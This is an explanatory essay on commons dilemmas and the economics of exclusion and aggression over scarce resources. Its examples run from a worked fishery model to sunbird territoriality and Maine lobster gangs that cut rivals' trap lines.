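# Commons dilemmas and how exclusion and aggression come to pay when resources run short

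## Why shared resources are overused, and when removing a rival pays

A commons dilemma is a conflict between what benefits each user of a shared resource and what benefits all the users together. Fisheries, pastures, forests and groundwater are the standard cases. A crew that lands more fish keeps the whole catch, but the smaller stock it leaves behind hurts every crew, so each crew has reason to fish more than they would all choose together. Most research on the problem is about how users come to take less. But a user who wants more fish can also try to reduce the number of people fishing. Users can fence off a ground, vote someone out, cut his nets or sink his boat. Whether removing a rival benefits the user, and whether the benefit grows when the resource runs short, depends on a few quantities that a small example can illustrate.

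### The resource and who may use it

In *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, the political scientist Ostrom (1990) defines a common-pool resource as a natural or man-made system large enough that keeping people out is costly, but not impossible. Whatever one user takes, such as a fish, is no longer available to the others, whereas any number of people can use the same weather forecast. Her examples include fishing grounds, irrigation canals, bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, whose users take processing time.

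Ostrom distinguishes the stock, which is what remains of the resource, from the flow, which is what it yields in each period. The flow depends on the stock. If a fish population of 1,000 tonnes grows by a tenth each year, its sustainable yield, the most a fleet can take each year without shrinking the stock, is 100 tonnes. If the fleet takes 150, it starts the next year with 950 tonnes and a sustainable yield of 95. Heavy use of a fishery or a forest today can destroy its capacity to produce anything later, whereas a crowded bridge usually recovers when the traffic thins out.

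Under open access, nobody has the right or the power to keep anyone out of a resource. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, sets rules for its members and keeps outsiders away. Economists long confused the two. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, objected that calling the fish of the high seas common property was a contradiction, because nobody owned them and nobody could turn a newcomer away. On the old European grazing commons, the co-owners shut out everyone else and often limited their own use as well. In England a villager's quota, called a stint, might be one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. Exclusion is therefore part of what common property means, and a group can practise it without violence.

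### Hardin's herdsman and Gordon's fishery

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) gave the best-known version of the argument that people overuse shared resources. He pictures a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from that animal, which Hardin scores as nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of −1, but all the herdsmen share the damage, so he bears only a fraction of it. He gains overall, so he adds the animal. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and they keep adding animals until they have ruined the pasture.

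Suppose, for example, that n users share a fishing ground. Each chooses an effort x, measured in days at sea, and earns x(120 − X) after costs, where X is the total effort of all users. A day's fishing earns 120 on an empty ground, and one less for every day that anyone spends there.

As a group, the users earn X(120 − X), which is greatest at X = 60, where the surplus is 3,600. Five users who keep to this plan fish 12 days each and earn 720 each. If one of them adds a thirteenth day, that day brings in 59 but takes 1 off each of his other twelve days, so he gains 47. The other four lose 12 each, or 48 in total, leaving the group 1 poorer. This is Hardin's calculation with numbers in place of his unspecified fractions. The user has no reason to stop at thirteen days, because his best reply to four restrained neighbours is 36 days, which earns him 1,296 and reduces each of them to 432.

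If all five users consider only their own earnings, they end up fishing 20 days each, so X = 100 and each earns 400. A user who then fished one day more would earn 21 × 19 = 399, and one who fished a day less would earn 19 × 21 = 399. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no user can gain by changing only their own. It is also a social dilemma, a situation in which people who each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off than they could have been. Here, each user earns 400 but could have earned 720 if all five had fished less.

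Hardin's herdsmen never stop adding animals, but the five fishers stop at 100 days in total because there are so few of them. With n users, each fishes 120/(n + 1) days and earns the square of that number. When there are five, each still bears a noticeable part of the crowding he causes. With 119 users, each fishes one day and earns 1, and total effort reaches 119 days. Hardin's conclusion therefore applies to a pasture that has many users and is open to all of them. The main historical objection to his account is that real commons, such as the alpine pastures of Törbel, often had owners and rules.

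Fishery economists had described the crowded case earlier. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) held that most of what people called depletion or overexploitation at sea stemmed from the fact that fish stocks "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the surplus left after boats and crews have earned what they could earn elsewhere. Gordon had spent the summer of 1951 surveying the fisheries of Prince Edward Island in Canada, where landings had not risen for years although the number of traps and fishermen had grown a good deal. He explained that a man thinking of joining a fishery looks at what the average fisherman there makes, and has no reason to consider how much his own arrival will add to the total catch or take off it.

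When X is 100, an extra day at sea earns 19 for the person who spends it but cuts the total surplus from 2,000 to 1,919. Somebody still comes, because 19 is better than nothing. Copes (1972) explains in *Factor Rents, Sole Ownership, and the Optimum Level of Fisheries Exploitation* that any rent that remains draws in more labour and capital. Entry ends at X = 120, where a day brings in nothing above its cost and the whole 3,600 has gone. The fishermen still have an income and the sea still has fish, but they are no better off for having a fishing ground. Coelho (2011) points out in *"On Rents of Fishing Grounds" Revisited* that the Danish economist Jens Warming had made much the same argument in 1911, but Gordon's version founded the field.

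Karpoff (2021) thinks it is a serious mistake to cite Hardin and Gordon as if they made the same point, as people often do. On his reading, Hardin attributes the problem to free choice in a world of limited capacity, and so proposes government coercion, while Gordon and the property-rights economists after him attribute it to use rights that are not exclusive. The second diagnosis fits the example better, since the same 120 yields a surplus of 3,600 or nothing depending on how many people can get in. It also makes exclusion central, which raises the question of how much a user would pay to have one fewer rival.

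### What one rival fewer is worth

If one of the five disappears and nobody takes the vacant place, the remaining four each increase their effort to 24 days, so total effort falls only from 100 to 96. Each of them now earns 576, which is 176 more than before.

| Users | Days each | Total days | Earnings each | Earnings together | Gain to each survivor if one user goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 176 |
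| 4 | 24 | 96 | 576 | 2,304 | 324 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 900 | 2,700 | 700 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | – |

A user who can drive a rival off for less than 176 therefore has a reason to do it. The attack raises the attacker's own return from the resource, so it is instrumentally useful and requires neither malice nor a separate reward. But the other three survivors also gain 176 each without doing anything. Exclusion is therefore a collective good, and users will undersupply it for the same reason that they undersupply restraint. If driving the rival off costs 300, no single user will do it, although the four would share a gain of 704. If it costs 100, any of them would do it, but each would prefer that another did.

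The free-riding problem shrinks as the group does. When only two users are left, removing the other is worth 2,000 to the one who remains, and nobody else shares the gain. When there are 119, a user who removes a neighbour gains less than 0.02. Under open access the gain disappears entirely, because a newcomer fills the gap. Gordon's fishermen would therefore gain nothing from sinking one boat, but they would gain a great deal from a barrier across the harbour mouth if they could pay for it and keep it closed. The sole owner's 3,600 also leaves out the cost of guarding. Ecologists call a resource defendable when the gain from exclusive use is greater than what guarding it uses up, and researchers have measured both for sunbirds at their flowers.

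Partial exclusion also leaves much of the dilemma unsolved. In a later article for Econlib, an online economics library, Hardin described how coastal states in the 1970s claimed the fish out to two hundred miles from shore. Foreign fleets had to leave, but each nation was left with a commons of its own. The table shows the same pattern, with four users without a rule still fishing 96 days when 60 would be best.

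Removing one of the five users raises the group's total earnings by 304, because the four survivors gain 704 between them and the one who leaves loses 400. The increase comes from less crowding. The survivors could in principle buy the fifth user out for a little over 400, or about 100 each, and still gain about 76 each. A buyout is better for them than a fight whenever each survivor would lose more than about 100 by fighting. If all five instead agreed on 12 days each, they would earn 720 each, more than each of the four earns after an expulsion. Even then, members would have a reason to want someone removed, because four users who restrain themselves earn 900 each, 180 more than before. That gain comes entirely out of the victim's share, and the total stays at 3,600.

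### What happens when the resource shrinks

In the example, scarcity weakens the incentive to fight, contrary to what one might expect. Suppose a bad year halves the return on an empty ground from 120 to 60. Five users now earn 100 each and four would earn 144 each, so removing a rival brings each remaining user 44, down from 176. Every gain falls to a quarter of its earlier size, including the sole owner's, which drops to 900. If an attacker loses 100 by fighting in either year, the attack yields a net gain in the good year and a net loss in the bad one. The size of the drop depends on the form the shortage takes. If crowding reduces returns twice as fast on ground that starts out just as rich, the gain from removal halves to 88. With six users on the original ground, removing one brings each of the others 106, which is also less than 176. All three changes are forms of resource pressure,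 meaning demand close to or above what the resource can supply, and all three reduce the gain from removing a rival.

Some historical evidence supports this arithmetic, since exclusion followed a rise in the resource's value in both England and continental Europe. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop deny that overgrazing caused the enclosure of the English commons. Lords enclosed the land when commercial wool made it more profitable to them, and on the continent they moved against villagers' forest rights when timber began to sell.

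So if scarcity does lead to attacks, something else must explain them. One candidate is a survival threshold, a minimum intake below which a user drops out or dies. If the threshold is 450 on the original fishing ground, five users earning 400 each would all fail, but four would earn 576 each and survive. Removing one user still brings each survivor 176, but it now also determines whether anyone is left. Even drawing straws to decide who leaves would be attractive, because each of the five would have a four-in-five chance of surviving, compared with none if they all stayed and fished as before.

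The threshold's effect depends on the current level of the resource, so scarcity does not steadily encourage violence. The following figures show this for a threshold of 450.

| Return on an empty ground | Each of five, no restraint | Each of four, no restraint | Each of five, group optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 469 | 676 | 845 |
| 120 | 400 | 576 | 720 |
| 100 | 278 | 400 | 500 |
| 60 | 100 | 144 | 180 |

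At 130 everyone survives, so nobody's survival depends on removing a rival. At 120, a drop of less than a tenth, the others survive only if one user is removed. At 100 two would have to go, and at 60 only a sole user survives. The last column shows the outcome when five users hold to the group optimum. At both 120 and 100 they all clear the threshold, so the danger at those levels comes from overuse, and a rule limiting use would save them as surely as an expulsion would. Only below about 95, where no rule can feed five, does scarcity by itself force somebody out. A good part of the fighting that seems to be caused by scarcity may therefore come from a failure to share a resource that could support everyone.

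Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, have a smoother version of the same idea. They formalise the common-sense view that scarcity makes people put more time and effort into taking things from each other. Their result depends on the assumption that consumption does more for the chance of survival as resources become scarcer. They also find that users who expect plenty later fight harder now, because survival is then worth more. Hunger also works against restraint. Ostrom remarks that people unsure of having enough food to last the year will give little weight to future harvests, so a promise of better fishing in ten years is unlikely to persuade them.

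The losses from fighting may change as the resource runs down. Sekeris (2014), in *The tragedy of the commons in a violent world*, added the option of violent seizure to a standard model in which two users harvest a shared resource over many periods. Without that option, users can hold each other to moderate harvests by threatening to overharvest for ever if anyone cheats. With it, they overharvest while the resource is plentiful and fight once it is scarce. Both can foresee the fight, and they know that it will end the shared harvest and with it any chance to punish cheating by overharvesting. The threat therefore can't restrain them in the last period before the fight or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier period.

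*Can Violence Harm Cooperation?* (De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, 2018) tested a simplified form of this model in the laboratory. Two players draw on a pool of 40 points that regrows by 30 per cent a round. In each round a player may take a low share (15 per cent), take a high share (23 per cent if both do it), or seize. Seizing destroys part of the pool and permanently splits the rest into two private halves. Neither player ends up with more than half, but the race to take from the pool ends, because whatever a player leaves in his half is still there for him in the next round.

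Whether seizure pays depends on how much of the pool it destroys. With the model's parameters, it pays when it destroys less than about 17 per cent. The damage is 60 per cent when the pool is full at 40 points and falls to zero at 25 points, so seizure starts to pay below 29.15 points. Two greedy players reach that level after one round. Regrowth matters just as much. If the pool grew back by more than about 43 per cent a round, it would expand under careful players, and in the model conflict would then never pay.

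The experiment involved 116 students at the University of York, half of them in a control version where seizure always destroyed 60 per cent and so was never profitable. The experimenters labelled the seizure button "chance" to keep moral feelings about violence out of the results. Where seizure could be profitable, players chose it much more often than the control group did from the third round on. They also chose the low share 12.1 percentage points less often, and this difference appeared in the opening round, before seizure made sense. That supports the claim that expecting a fight undermines restraint beforehand. The evidence that people would otherwise cooperate is weaker, since players in the control version took the low share only 23.3 per cent of the time. The experimenters also wrote into the rules that conflict does less damage as the stock declines, whereas Sekeris had derived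 this by assuming that users choose how much to invest in fighting, and so do less damage when there is less to win. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether real fights become less destructive as a stock declines, and starving rivals might fight harder.

Whether scarcity makes aggression more or less worthwhile thus depends on where the survival threshold lies, how fast the resource regrows and how much a fighter stands to lose at that stock level. There is a trace of this in Hardin's own essay, where tribal wars, poaching and disease had kept people and cattle below what the land could carry, and the ruin began when peace arrived.

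### Telling an attack from a fine, and both from spite

Exclusion and aggression can each leave a user with less, and some acts are both. Exclusion means keeping other users away from all or part of the resource, whether by force, by rule or by vote. Aggression, or attack, means harming or disabling another user, whether or not the attacker gains anything. A harbour that refuses a stranger a mooring excludes him without harming anything he owns. A man who slashes his neighbour's nets for fun has committed an attack, but he may not have excluded anyone.

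A sanction is harm or a fine that users impose on somebody for breaking a rule. If the five users have agreed on 12 days each, a cheat can raise his earnings from 720 to 1,296, so a fine has to exceed 576 and be reasonably certain to deter him. The sanction is meant to change his behavior while he stays in the group. An attack by a rival targets a person for being there, so obeying every rule would not protect him. Sanctions and attacks can look identical to an outsider, who can tell them apart only by knowing what the rule was and whether the victim had broken it.

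Spite is harming someone at a loss to oneself, without any material return. It is hard to identify in a commons because nearly any injury to a rival leaves more for everyone else. If a user spends 50 to put a competitor out of action and earns 176 more as a result, the profit is enough to explain the act. If he spends 300 for the same 176, he may be spiteful, but he may also have misjudged the costs or expect further gains in later seasons. The clearest evidence of spite comes from settings where the harm cannot benefit the attacker, now or later.

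The arithmetic above assumes that users calculate, but many users of a commons do not. Experiments on this question often use two kinds of computer program. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It begins by acting more or less at random, and training makes an action more likely after reward has followed it, often over millions of steps. Such an agent may start to attack because attacks led to more reward during training, though nobody told it that rivals compete for the same food. In a language-model agent, a large language model trained on great quantities of text chooses actions from a written description of its situation. It usually has not practised the game itself. Its first move already draws on what people have written about fishing, fairness and war, and the wording of the description can change that move even when the payoffs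 stay the same.

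## Sunbirds guarding flowers, and the range in which defence repays its cost

Some birds spend part of every day driving rivals off a patch of ground, while others feed side by side in flocks. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, the ornithologist Jerram Brown (1964) explained the difference by arguing that natural selection should favour a territory only where animals must compete for a scarce resource and that resource is economically defendable. A resource is economically defendable when an individual gains more by keeping others away than it loses in time, energy, missed opportunities and risk of injury.

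Brandt's cormorants nest on cliffs along the Pacific coast of North America and catch all their food at sea. No cormorant can guard a stretch of open water, however fierce the competition for fish, so the males defend only the nest and a few feet of rock around it. A sage grouse cock could defend a feeding ground for his chicks, but food is plentiful in the breeding season and he would gain nothing by it. Instead, he fights over a small display ground where the hens come to choose a mate.

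Brown counted gains to the individual rather than to the population. The zoologist Wynne-Edwards had proposed that territories evolved to limit populations. Brown replied that if birds that defend nothing benefit as much as those that do, the defenders gain no advantage and their genes will not spread. The argument has the same form as the free-rider problem in a fishery.

### What chasing costs a sunbird

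Frank Gill and Larry Wolf measured what golden-winged sunbirds near Lake Naivasha in Kenya gain and lose by defending flowers, the two sides of Brown's balance. The birds weigh about 15 grams, live mainly on nectar, and have such small reserves that a day without food can kill them. Gill told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, that the project began as a general plan to measure costs and benefits in animal behaviour, and called Brown's papers "seminal".

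A teaching text, College of the Holy Cross' *Modeling Resource Competition*, works through their 1975 calculation. Sitting costs a sunbird 0.4 kilocalories (kcal) an hour, foraging about 1.0 and chasing intruders 3.0. The bird needs about 13 kcal a day in all, including 14 hours of sleep. A microlitre of nectar, a millionth of a litre, supplies 0.0007 kcal, and a visit to a flower takes 1.5 seconds. If each flower holds one microlitre, the bird has to make about 18,600 visits, which take 7.74 of its ten waking hours. Twice as much nectar per flower halves the time:

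foraging hours per day = 7.74 ÷ microlitres of nectar per flower

Suppose that undefended flowers hold 2 microlitres of nectar, because every passing bird drinks from them, and that flowers in a guarded patch hold 3. The owner then needs 2.58 hours of foraging instead of 3.87. If it spends the spare 1.3 hours sitting, which uses 0.6 kcal an hour less than foraging, it saves 0.78 kcal. Chasing uses 2.6 kcal an hour more than sitting, so the saved energy is enough for 18 minutes of chasing. Gill and Wolf's birds spent about 17 minutes a day on defence.

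If undefended flowers hold 4 microlitres of nectar and guarded ones 6, guarding still increases the nectar by half but saves the bird only 0.64 hours of foraging. That saving offsets 9 minutes of chasing, so a bird that chased for 17 minutes would do worse than one that shared.

| Nectar per undefended flower (microlitres) | Foraging hours without defence | Minutes of chasing that half as much nectar again would pay for | Nectar per defended flower needed to repay 17 minutes of chasing |
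|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 18 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 12 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 9 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 6 | 124 |

When flowers are nearly empty, a slight increase in nectar saves a sunbird enough energy to make up for what it uses guarding them. When flowers already hold more than about 6.3 microlitres each, no increase is enough, because chasing intruders would use more energy than the bird would save even if it never had to forage again.

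In the five-user fishery, by contrast, a richer fishing ground made removing a rival more valuable. A fisher gains from every extra fish, whereas a sunbird that has taken its 13 kcal gains only more time to perch. Whether scarcity gives users more reason to exclude others therefore depends partly on whether they want a fixed amount or as much as they can get.

The close match between 17 and 18 minutes is weaker evidence than it looks. Gill and Wolf took the birds' resting metabolism from a related species and the energy used in flight from an equation for other birds. The result also depends on the assumed rise in nectar from 2 to 3 microlitres, and the calculation leaves out injuries. Guarding may not have caused the difference in nectar, since owners might have chosen better flowers.

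Gill and Wolf's 1979 follow-up study, *Nectar Loss by Golden-winged Sunbirds to Competitors*, bears on that last doubt. They marked up to 100 flower heads in each plot and recorded every visit over four hours of the morning. Territorial males lost 8 per cent of the available nectar to other birds, and males without territories lost at least 36 per cent. Without those losses, the undefended flowers would have given a male 4.4 microlitres a visit and the defended ones 3.9, so the owners did better because they kept others out, not because their flowers were richer to begin with. Gill and Wolf estimated that competitors forced males without territories to forage 72 per cent longer each day, and owners 17 per cent longer.

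Most of the territorial birds were observed in 1973, a dry year when flowers were scarce, and most of the non-territorial birds in 1975, which was wetter. In 1975 undefended flowers yielded 2.7 microlitres a visit. According to the model, a territory had to yield between 4.0 and 5.5 to be worth defending, depending on how much chasing it required. Gill and Wolf conclude that defence would not have been worthwhile, because the flowers could have supplied only 4.4 even without competitors. But an owner who lost 8 per cent of that would still have had about 4.0, which was just enough if intruders were few. The birds' behaviour is consistent with the model, but conditions in 1975 were too close to the threshold to test it severely.

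### Too little food and too much

Sunbirds also gave up territories when nectar ran very low. Gill and Wolf recorded the owners' lowest intakes, below 2 microlitres a flower, just before the birds abandoned their patches. The table does not explain this, because it shows only whether a bird does better by guarding than by sharing, and a bird that does better by guarding can still starve.

In *Threshold model of feeding territoriality* (*Science*, 1976), Carpenter and MacMillen tested a model that predicts birds will hold territories only when the food supply is between two levels. Below the lower level, a patch cannot provide enough energy both to support its owner and to defend it. Above the upper level, the bird gets all it needs without defending anything.

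Suppose a bird needs 13 kcal a day, plus 1 more if it guards a patch. A bird that guards gets nine-tenths of the nectar the patch produces, and a bird that shares gets half. The guarding bird needs 14 kcal, so the patch must produce at least 15.6 kcal a day to support it. A bird that shares needs the patch to produce at least 26. Between 15.6 and 26, a bird can meet its needs from the patch only by guarding it.

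If a drought cuts production from 30 kcal to 20, territories should appear. If the drought continues and production falls to 12, they should disappear, because the birds have to look for food elsewhere. Worsening scarcity can therefore end exclusion as well as start it. A researcher who visited only when production was at 30 and at 12 would find no territories either time, and might wrongly conclude that scarcity had no effect on territoriality.

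Carpenter and MacMillen tested the model on Hawaiian honeycreepers, which also drink nectar. They compared the energy that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of birds that held territories and birds that did not. The results supported the model. Whether a bird set up a territory depended more on nectar production than on the number of intruders or the spacing of the flowers.

Abundant food may not always end territoriality, however. Brown pointed to bay-breasted warblers during outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar they eat. Food is then plentiful, but so are warblers, and a male without a territory does not breed. An aggressive male can leave more offspring than his neighbours by keeping some of them from nesting, even if he gains no food. In a study that measured only food, his fighting would look like wasted energy and probably like spite, but it is not spite,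 because he gains a larger share of the next generation.

### When intruders multiply

More rivals and less food affect a territory owner differently. Suppose that newcomers reduce a sharing bird's portion from a half to a quarter and raise the energy an owner spends on guarding from 1 kcal a day to 5. Sharing now provides enough only when the patch produces at least 52 kcal, so birds have reason to defend much richer patches than before. But the patch must also produce at least 20 kcal for an owner to sustain its defence. A territory that produced 18 kcal would have been worth holding before the newcomers came but not afterwards.

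*Population density, resource patterning and territoriality* (1981) reports a similar effect in an aquarium experiment with pygmy sunfish. When prey was scattered at random, males held territories only at an intermediate density of fish. At low and high densities they swam freely, as the females did. When the prey lay in a predictable clump in the centre, males held territories at every density. A compact patch is easier to guard, so a male could presumably keep even a large crowd away from it.

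Intruders also affect how much ground an owner defends. Earlier studies had usually found that territories shrink as food becomes denser, which may be because the owner needs less space to feed itself. But rich patches also attract more intruders, and a smaller territory is easier to hold against them. Eberhard and Ewald (1994), in *Food availability, intrusion pressure and territory size*, tried to separate the two influences in Anna's hummingbirds. Where food was abundant, territories were smaller when intruders came more often, even after a statistical correction for the food supply. The amount of food had a detectable effect on territory size only when intrusion was high and the owners had already been defending for three days.

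Eberhard and Ewald also cite experiments on two reef fishes whose territories shrank when researchers added competitors but not when they changed the food supply. This need not contradict the honeycreeper result, which concerned whether a bird held a territory, not how large it was. Whether a territory is worth having may depend on food, while how much of it the owner can keep may depend on the number of intruders. Researchers who vary food without controlling the number of intruders can therefore mistake an effect of intruders for an effect of food.

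### Human foragers

In 1978 the anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied Brown's idea to people. They considered how predictable food is as well as how dense, because the effort of guarding a place is worthwhile only if food will be there later. They predicted that people would hold territories where food is dense and reliably found in the same places. If food is dense but its location shifts, people would do better to move around and share information about where it is. If it is both sparse and unpredictable, they would scatter and wander.

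Dyson-Hudson and Smith used the native peoples of the Great Basin in the western United States as one of their examples. The Owens Valley Paiute lived in a well-watered valley with reliable supplies of seeds, and they defended territories. The Western Shoshone depended on pine nuts and seeds that might fail in one place and be plentiful in another, and they mostly held no territories. According to Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality among Human Foragers*, Dyson-Hudson and Smith found the same pattern among the northern Ojibwa of Canada and the Karimojong of Uganda, who held territories only where resources were dense and predictable.

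Cashdan found the opposite among four Bushman, or San, groups of the Kalahari. The groups least tolerant of outsiders lived where food was sparsest and least predictable. The !Kung had about 400 millimetres of rain a year, which varied by 25 to 30 per cent. The !Ko had about 325 millimetres, which varied by 50 to 70 per cent, and no staple food plant.

She explained this by how people keep others out. The Vedda of Sri Lanka guarded a perimeter, much as a bird does. They carved the figure of a man with a drawn bow into tree trunks along the border and might shoot an intruder. Their territories were only two or three hours' walk across. Patrolling takes more effort as the area grows, so perimeter defence fails when food is sparse and people need a large range. The Bushmen instead controlled who could join the group that used the land. Visitors had to ask permission, which hosts almost never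 refused, but the hosts would later ease an unwelcome guest out of the band.

A stranger could in principle walk in without asking, but territories in such country often covered more than a thousand square miles, and a trespasser who had come a long way for melons or roots would have to stay long enough for the residents to notice. He would also lack their knowledge of where the food was that year. If he asked, he got that information and was obliged to return the favour when his own land did better.

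The evidence for this reversal is thin. Cashdan compared only four groups, each described by different ethnographers, and used rainfall as a stand-in for food. She also counted any control over the use of resources as territoriality. Under a definition that requires a defended border, the Bushmen would not be territorial at all. Still, her explanation weighs the gains from defence against the effort, as Brown's does, and changes only the effort involved. A bird has to cover more ground as food thins out, and eventually patrolling uses more energy than the food provides. Deciding who belongs to a group does not get harder as its land gets larger, so people can go on excluding outsiders at levels of scarcity where a sunbird would have left.

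## Lobster fishing in Maine, where harbour groups hold territory by damaging rivals' gear

Lobster fishermen in Maine, in the north-eastern United States, control who may join a harbour's group and guard the water it fishes. A state licence gives a person the legal right to set traps, which rest on the sea floor under a floating buoy, but in practice he also needs the consent of the fishermen at a harbour. These fishermen treat the water around their harbour as theirs, although they have no legal title to it, and destroy the gear of people they have not accepted.

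Most of what outsiders know about Maine's lobster territories comes from the anthropologist James Acheson. Acheson (1972) recalled that he grew up inland in Maine, only vaguely aware that lobstermen had territories, and began to investigate after finding evidence of their rules. According to the legal writer Avi Perry, Acheson spent fifteen years collecting information in communities along the central coast, from Bailey Island to Brooksville. He published *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* in 1988. He watched people fish, interviewed them, and in later projects sent questionnaires to thousands of licence holders. Much of what he was investigating was criminal, so his work is probably a better guide to the rules than to how often people enforce them.

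### Acceptance, warnings and cut lines

Acheson called the groups harbour gangs. Waring and Acheson (2017) report in *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* that a gang may have as few as eight boats and rarely has more than 50. Most members live in one harbour town, where their families have lived for a long time. A gang more readily accepts a local fisherman's relative who started as a teenager with a few traps. Someone who arrives with an income from elsewhere and sets many traps at once is treated more roughly, and the gang may never accept him.

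A territory usually covers less than 100 square miles. Waring and Acheson consider it defendable, partly because a mature lobster moves within a range of only 32 kilometres a year. But a square territory of 100 square miles is 16 kilometres across, so a gang cannot count on later catching every lobster it spares.

Gangs start with spoken warnings. An intruder who ignores them may haul up his traps and find the doors open and the lobsters gone, which the trade magazine National Fisherman describes as one of the milder messages. If he stays, somebody cuts the lines between his traps and their buoys so that he can't find the traps. The fishing news site FiskerForum reported that each trap costs $70 to $100 to replace. One man in Penobscot Bay lost at least 71 traps between August and October 2018, which would cost about $5,000 to $7,100 to replace, not counting the lost catch. Prosecutors charged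 two lobstermen and two of their crew. According to the Associated Press, the four faced fines, restitution and up to a year in prison.

Open violence is much riskier for the attacker than cutting a rival's lines. Cutting a line takes a moment, and the owner may never learn who did it, whereas a man who rams a boat identifies himself to the victim and the police. Cutting lines in secret still carries some risk, because victims often retaliate against whoever they suspect.

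The gang sees a cut line as a sanction because the intruder broke a rule after a warning, but the intruder sees it as an attack by a rival. He holds a valid licence and never agreed to the rule, and if he has no family in the harbour, he may be unable to satisfy the gang however he behaves.

### Closed boundaries and mixed water

Acheson distinguished two kinds of territory. Most mainland harbours have nucleated territories, where the harbour gang's claim is strong close to home and weakens with distance, until boats from several harbours fish the same water. Around islands, and at a few mainland harbours in Penobscot Bay, gangs hold perimeter-defended territories. Fishermen there know the boundary to the yard, and the gang defends the whole area inside it. These gangs are smaller and harder to join, and on some islands a member's family must own land.

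Acheson found that fishermen in perimeter-defended areas caught more lobsters per trap, landed larger ones and earned more. Fewer boats could explain all three differences, since lobsters that escape the traps for another season have time to grow. But in the 1970s four island gangs with defended perimeters also began limiting how many traps each member could set. In the five-user fishery described earlier, removing one user raises the return on a day's fishing from 20 to 24, while an agreed limit of 12 days each raises it to 60. The higher catch per trap may therefore be due more to members limiting their own fishing than to the absence of outsiders.

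Exclusion may still make restraint possible, because members have little reason to leave lobsters for strangers to take. In 1984 the state closed the waters around Swan's Island to mainland boats and imposed a low trap limit. Waring and Acheson say the limit, 475 traps, cut costs and raised incomes, but the fishermen gained protection from outsiders at the same time, so the island's history does not separate the effects of restraint and exclusion. Causation may also run the other way, since gangs consider the value of a ground when they decide whether to fight for it. If they defend the best grounds most firmly, the owners of those grounds would earn more even if the defence achieved nothing.

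### When invading or defending pays

Acheson and the economist Roy Gardner used game theory to explain how the territories developed, in *Strategies, Conflict, and the Emergence of Territoriality* (2004) and *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry* (2005). In their models, groups of fishermen decide whether to invade other groups' water and whether to defend their own. Acheson and Gardner explain three successive stages of the past century as Nash equilibria, and attribute the shifts between them to changes in technology, travel costs, lobster ecology, law enforcement and the ability to organise an attack or a defence.

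A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how such an explanation works. Suppose a ground is worth 100 to the gang that owns it, but 50 to each side if the owners let outsiders stay. The owners can drive outsiders off by cutting their traps, but this takes time, brings retaliation and risks prosecution. They will defend the ground if they would lose less by cutting traps than the 50 they would lose by sharing. The outsiders will come only if the trip costs less than 50 and they expect no defence.

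| Cost to outsiders of fishing there | Cost to owners of driving them off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | Any | Outsiders stay at home and the owners need no defence |
| Below 50 | Below 50 | Outsiders stay away because the owners would cut their traps |
| Below 50 | Above 50 | Both gangs fish the ground |

According to Waring and Acheson, lobstermen before 1900 used small boats without engines and worked close to shore, often beside their own land, so few could reach anyone else's ground. Engines extended their range in the 1920s. Neighbouring gangs fought bitterly over water near the harbours and ended up with firmer boundaries. Around 1960, men from upper Muscongus Bay began fishing at the mouth of the bay in autumn and winter, on ground that fishermen from New Harbor and Round Pond were using. After years of trap cutting on both sides, the newcomers established themselves and the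 outer bay became a mixed area.

The same arithmetic can produce a nucleated territory. If driving outsiders off costs the owners 10 for every mile from the harbour, they will defend the first five miles and share the water beyond. An island gang that meets often and agrees on who will go out might drive them off for 5 a mile, and could then defend ten miles.

In this game, nobody cuts traps, because outsiders stay away from territory they expect to be defended. Real gangs fight when they misjudge each other, or when a new engine or warden has changed the effort or risk involved and nobody yet knows by how much.

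The effect of a shortage depends on where it occurs. Suppose the outsiders' trip costs 20 and defence costs the owners 30, and the threat of cut traps keeps the outsiders away. If the value of the ground halves, the owners lose only 25 by sharing it, which is less than the cost of defence. The outsiders still gain 5 by coming, so in a bad year they can fish there unopposed. If the lobster catch fails only on the outsiders' own ground, the owners have as much reason to fight as before, but the outsiders give up less by leaving home and so have more reason to come. An uneven shortage is therefore more likely to start an invasion than one that affects everyone.

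Acheson and Gardner list enough causes to fit many possible histories. Unless someone measures the costs of travel and defence separately from the outcome, it is easy to infer afterwards that a gang gave up its ground because defence cost too much.

### Who takes the risk

Each member of a gang decides for himself whether to cut rivals' traps. The man who does it risks his own gear and a criminal record, but every member benefits if he succeeds. If holding a ground is worth 50 to the gang, each boat gains about 6 in a gang of eight but only 1 in a gang of fifty. If a man values the risk to himself at 3, cutting traps is in his own interest in the small gang but not in the large one. This fits the small island gangs with their closed boundaries, but doesn't explain why anyone defends the larger mainland territories.

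Waring and Acheson explain territorial defence by cultural group selection, a process in which customs spread because groups that have them do better than groups that lack them. The process requires that groups differ in their customs and that the more successful customs spread further, either because other groups copy them or because groups without them shrink or disappear. A custom of defending the harbour could then become common even though each defender would do better by not taking part.

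The gangs clearly differ in how they defend territory and whom they admit, but the evidence that successful customs spread between them is weaker. In 2002 fishermen from Isle au Haut saw two other islands do well with protected zones and asked the legislature for their own, but they did not get it. Waring and Acheson found few well-documented cases of one gang copying another, and no direct evidence that territorial tactics spread this way. They rule out other ways for customs to spread, because gangs seldom die out or split and fishermen rarely move between them. They also concede that they can identify only in retrospect the level at which selection acted.

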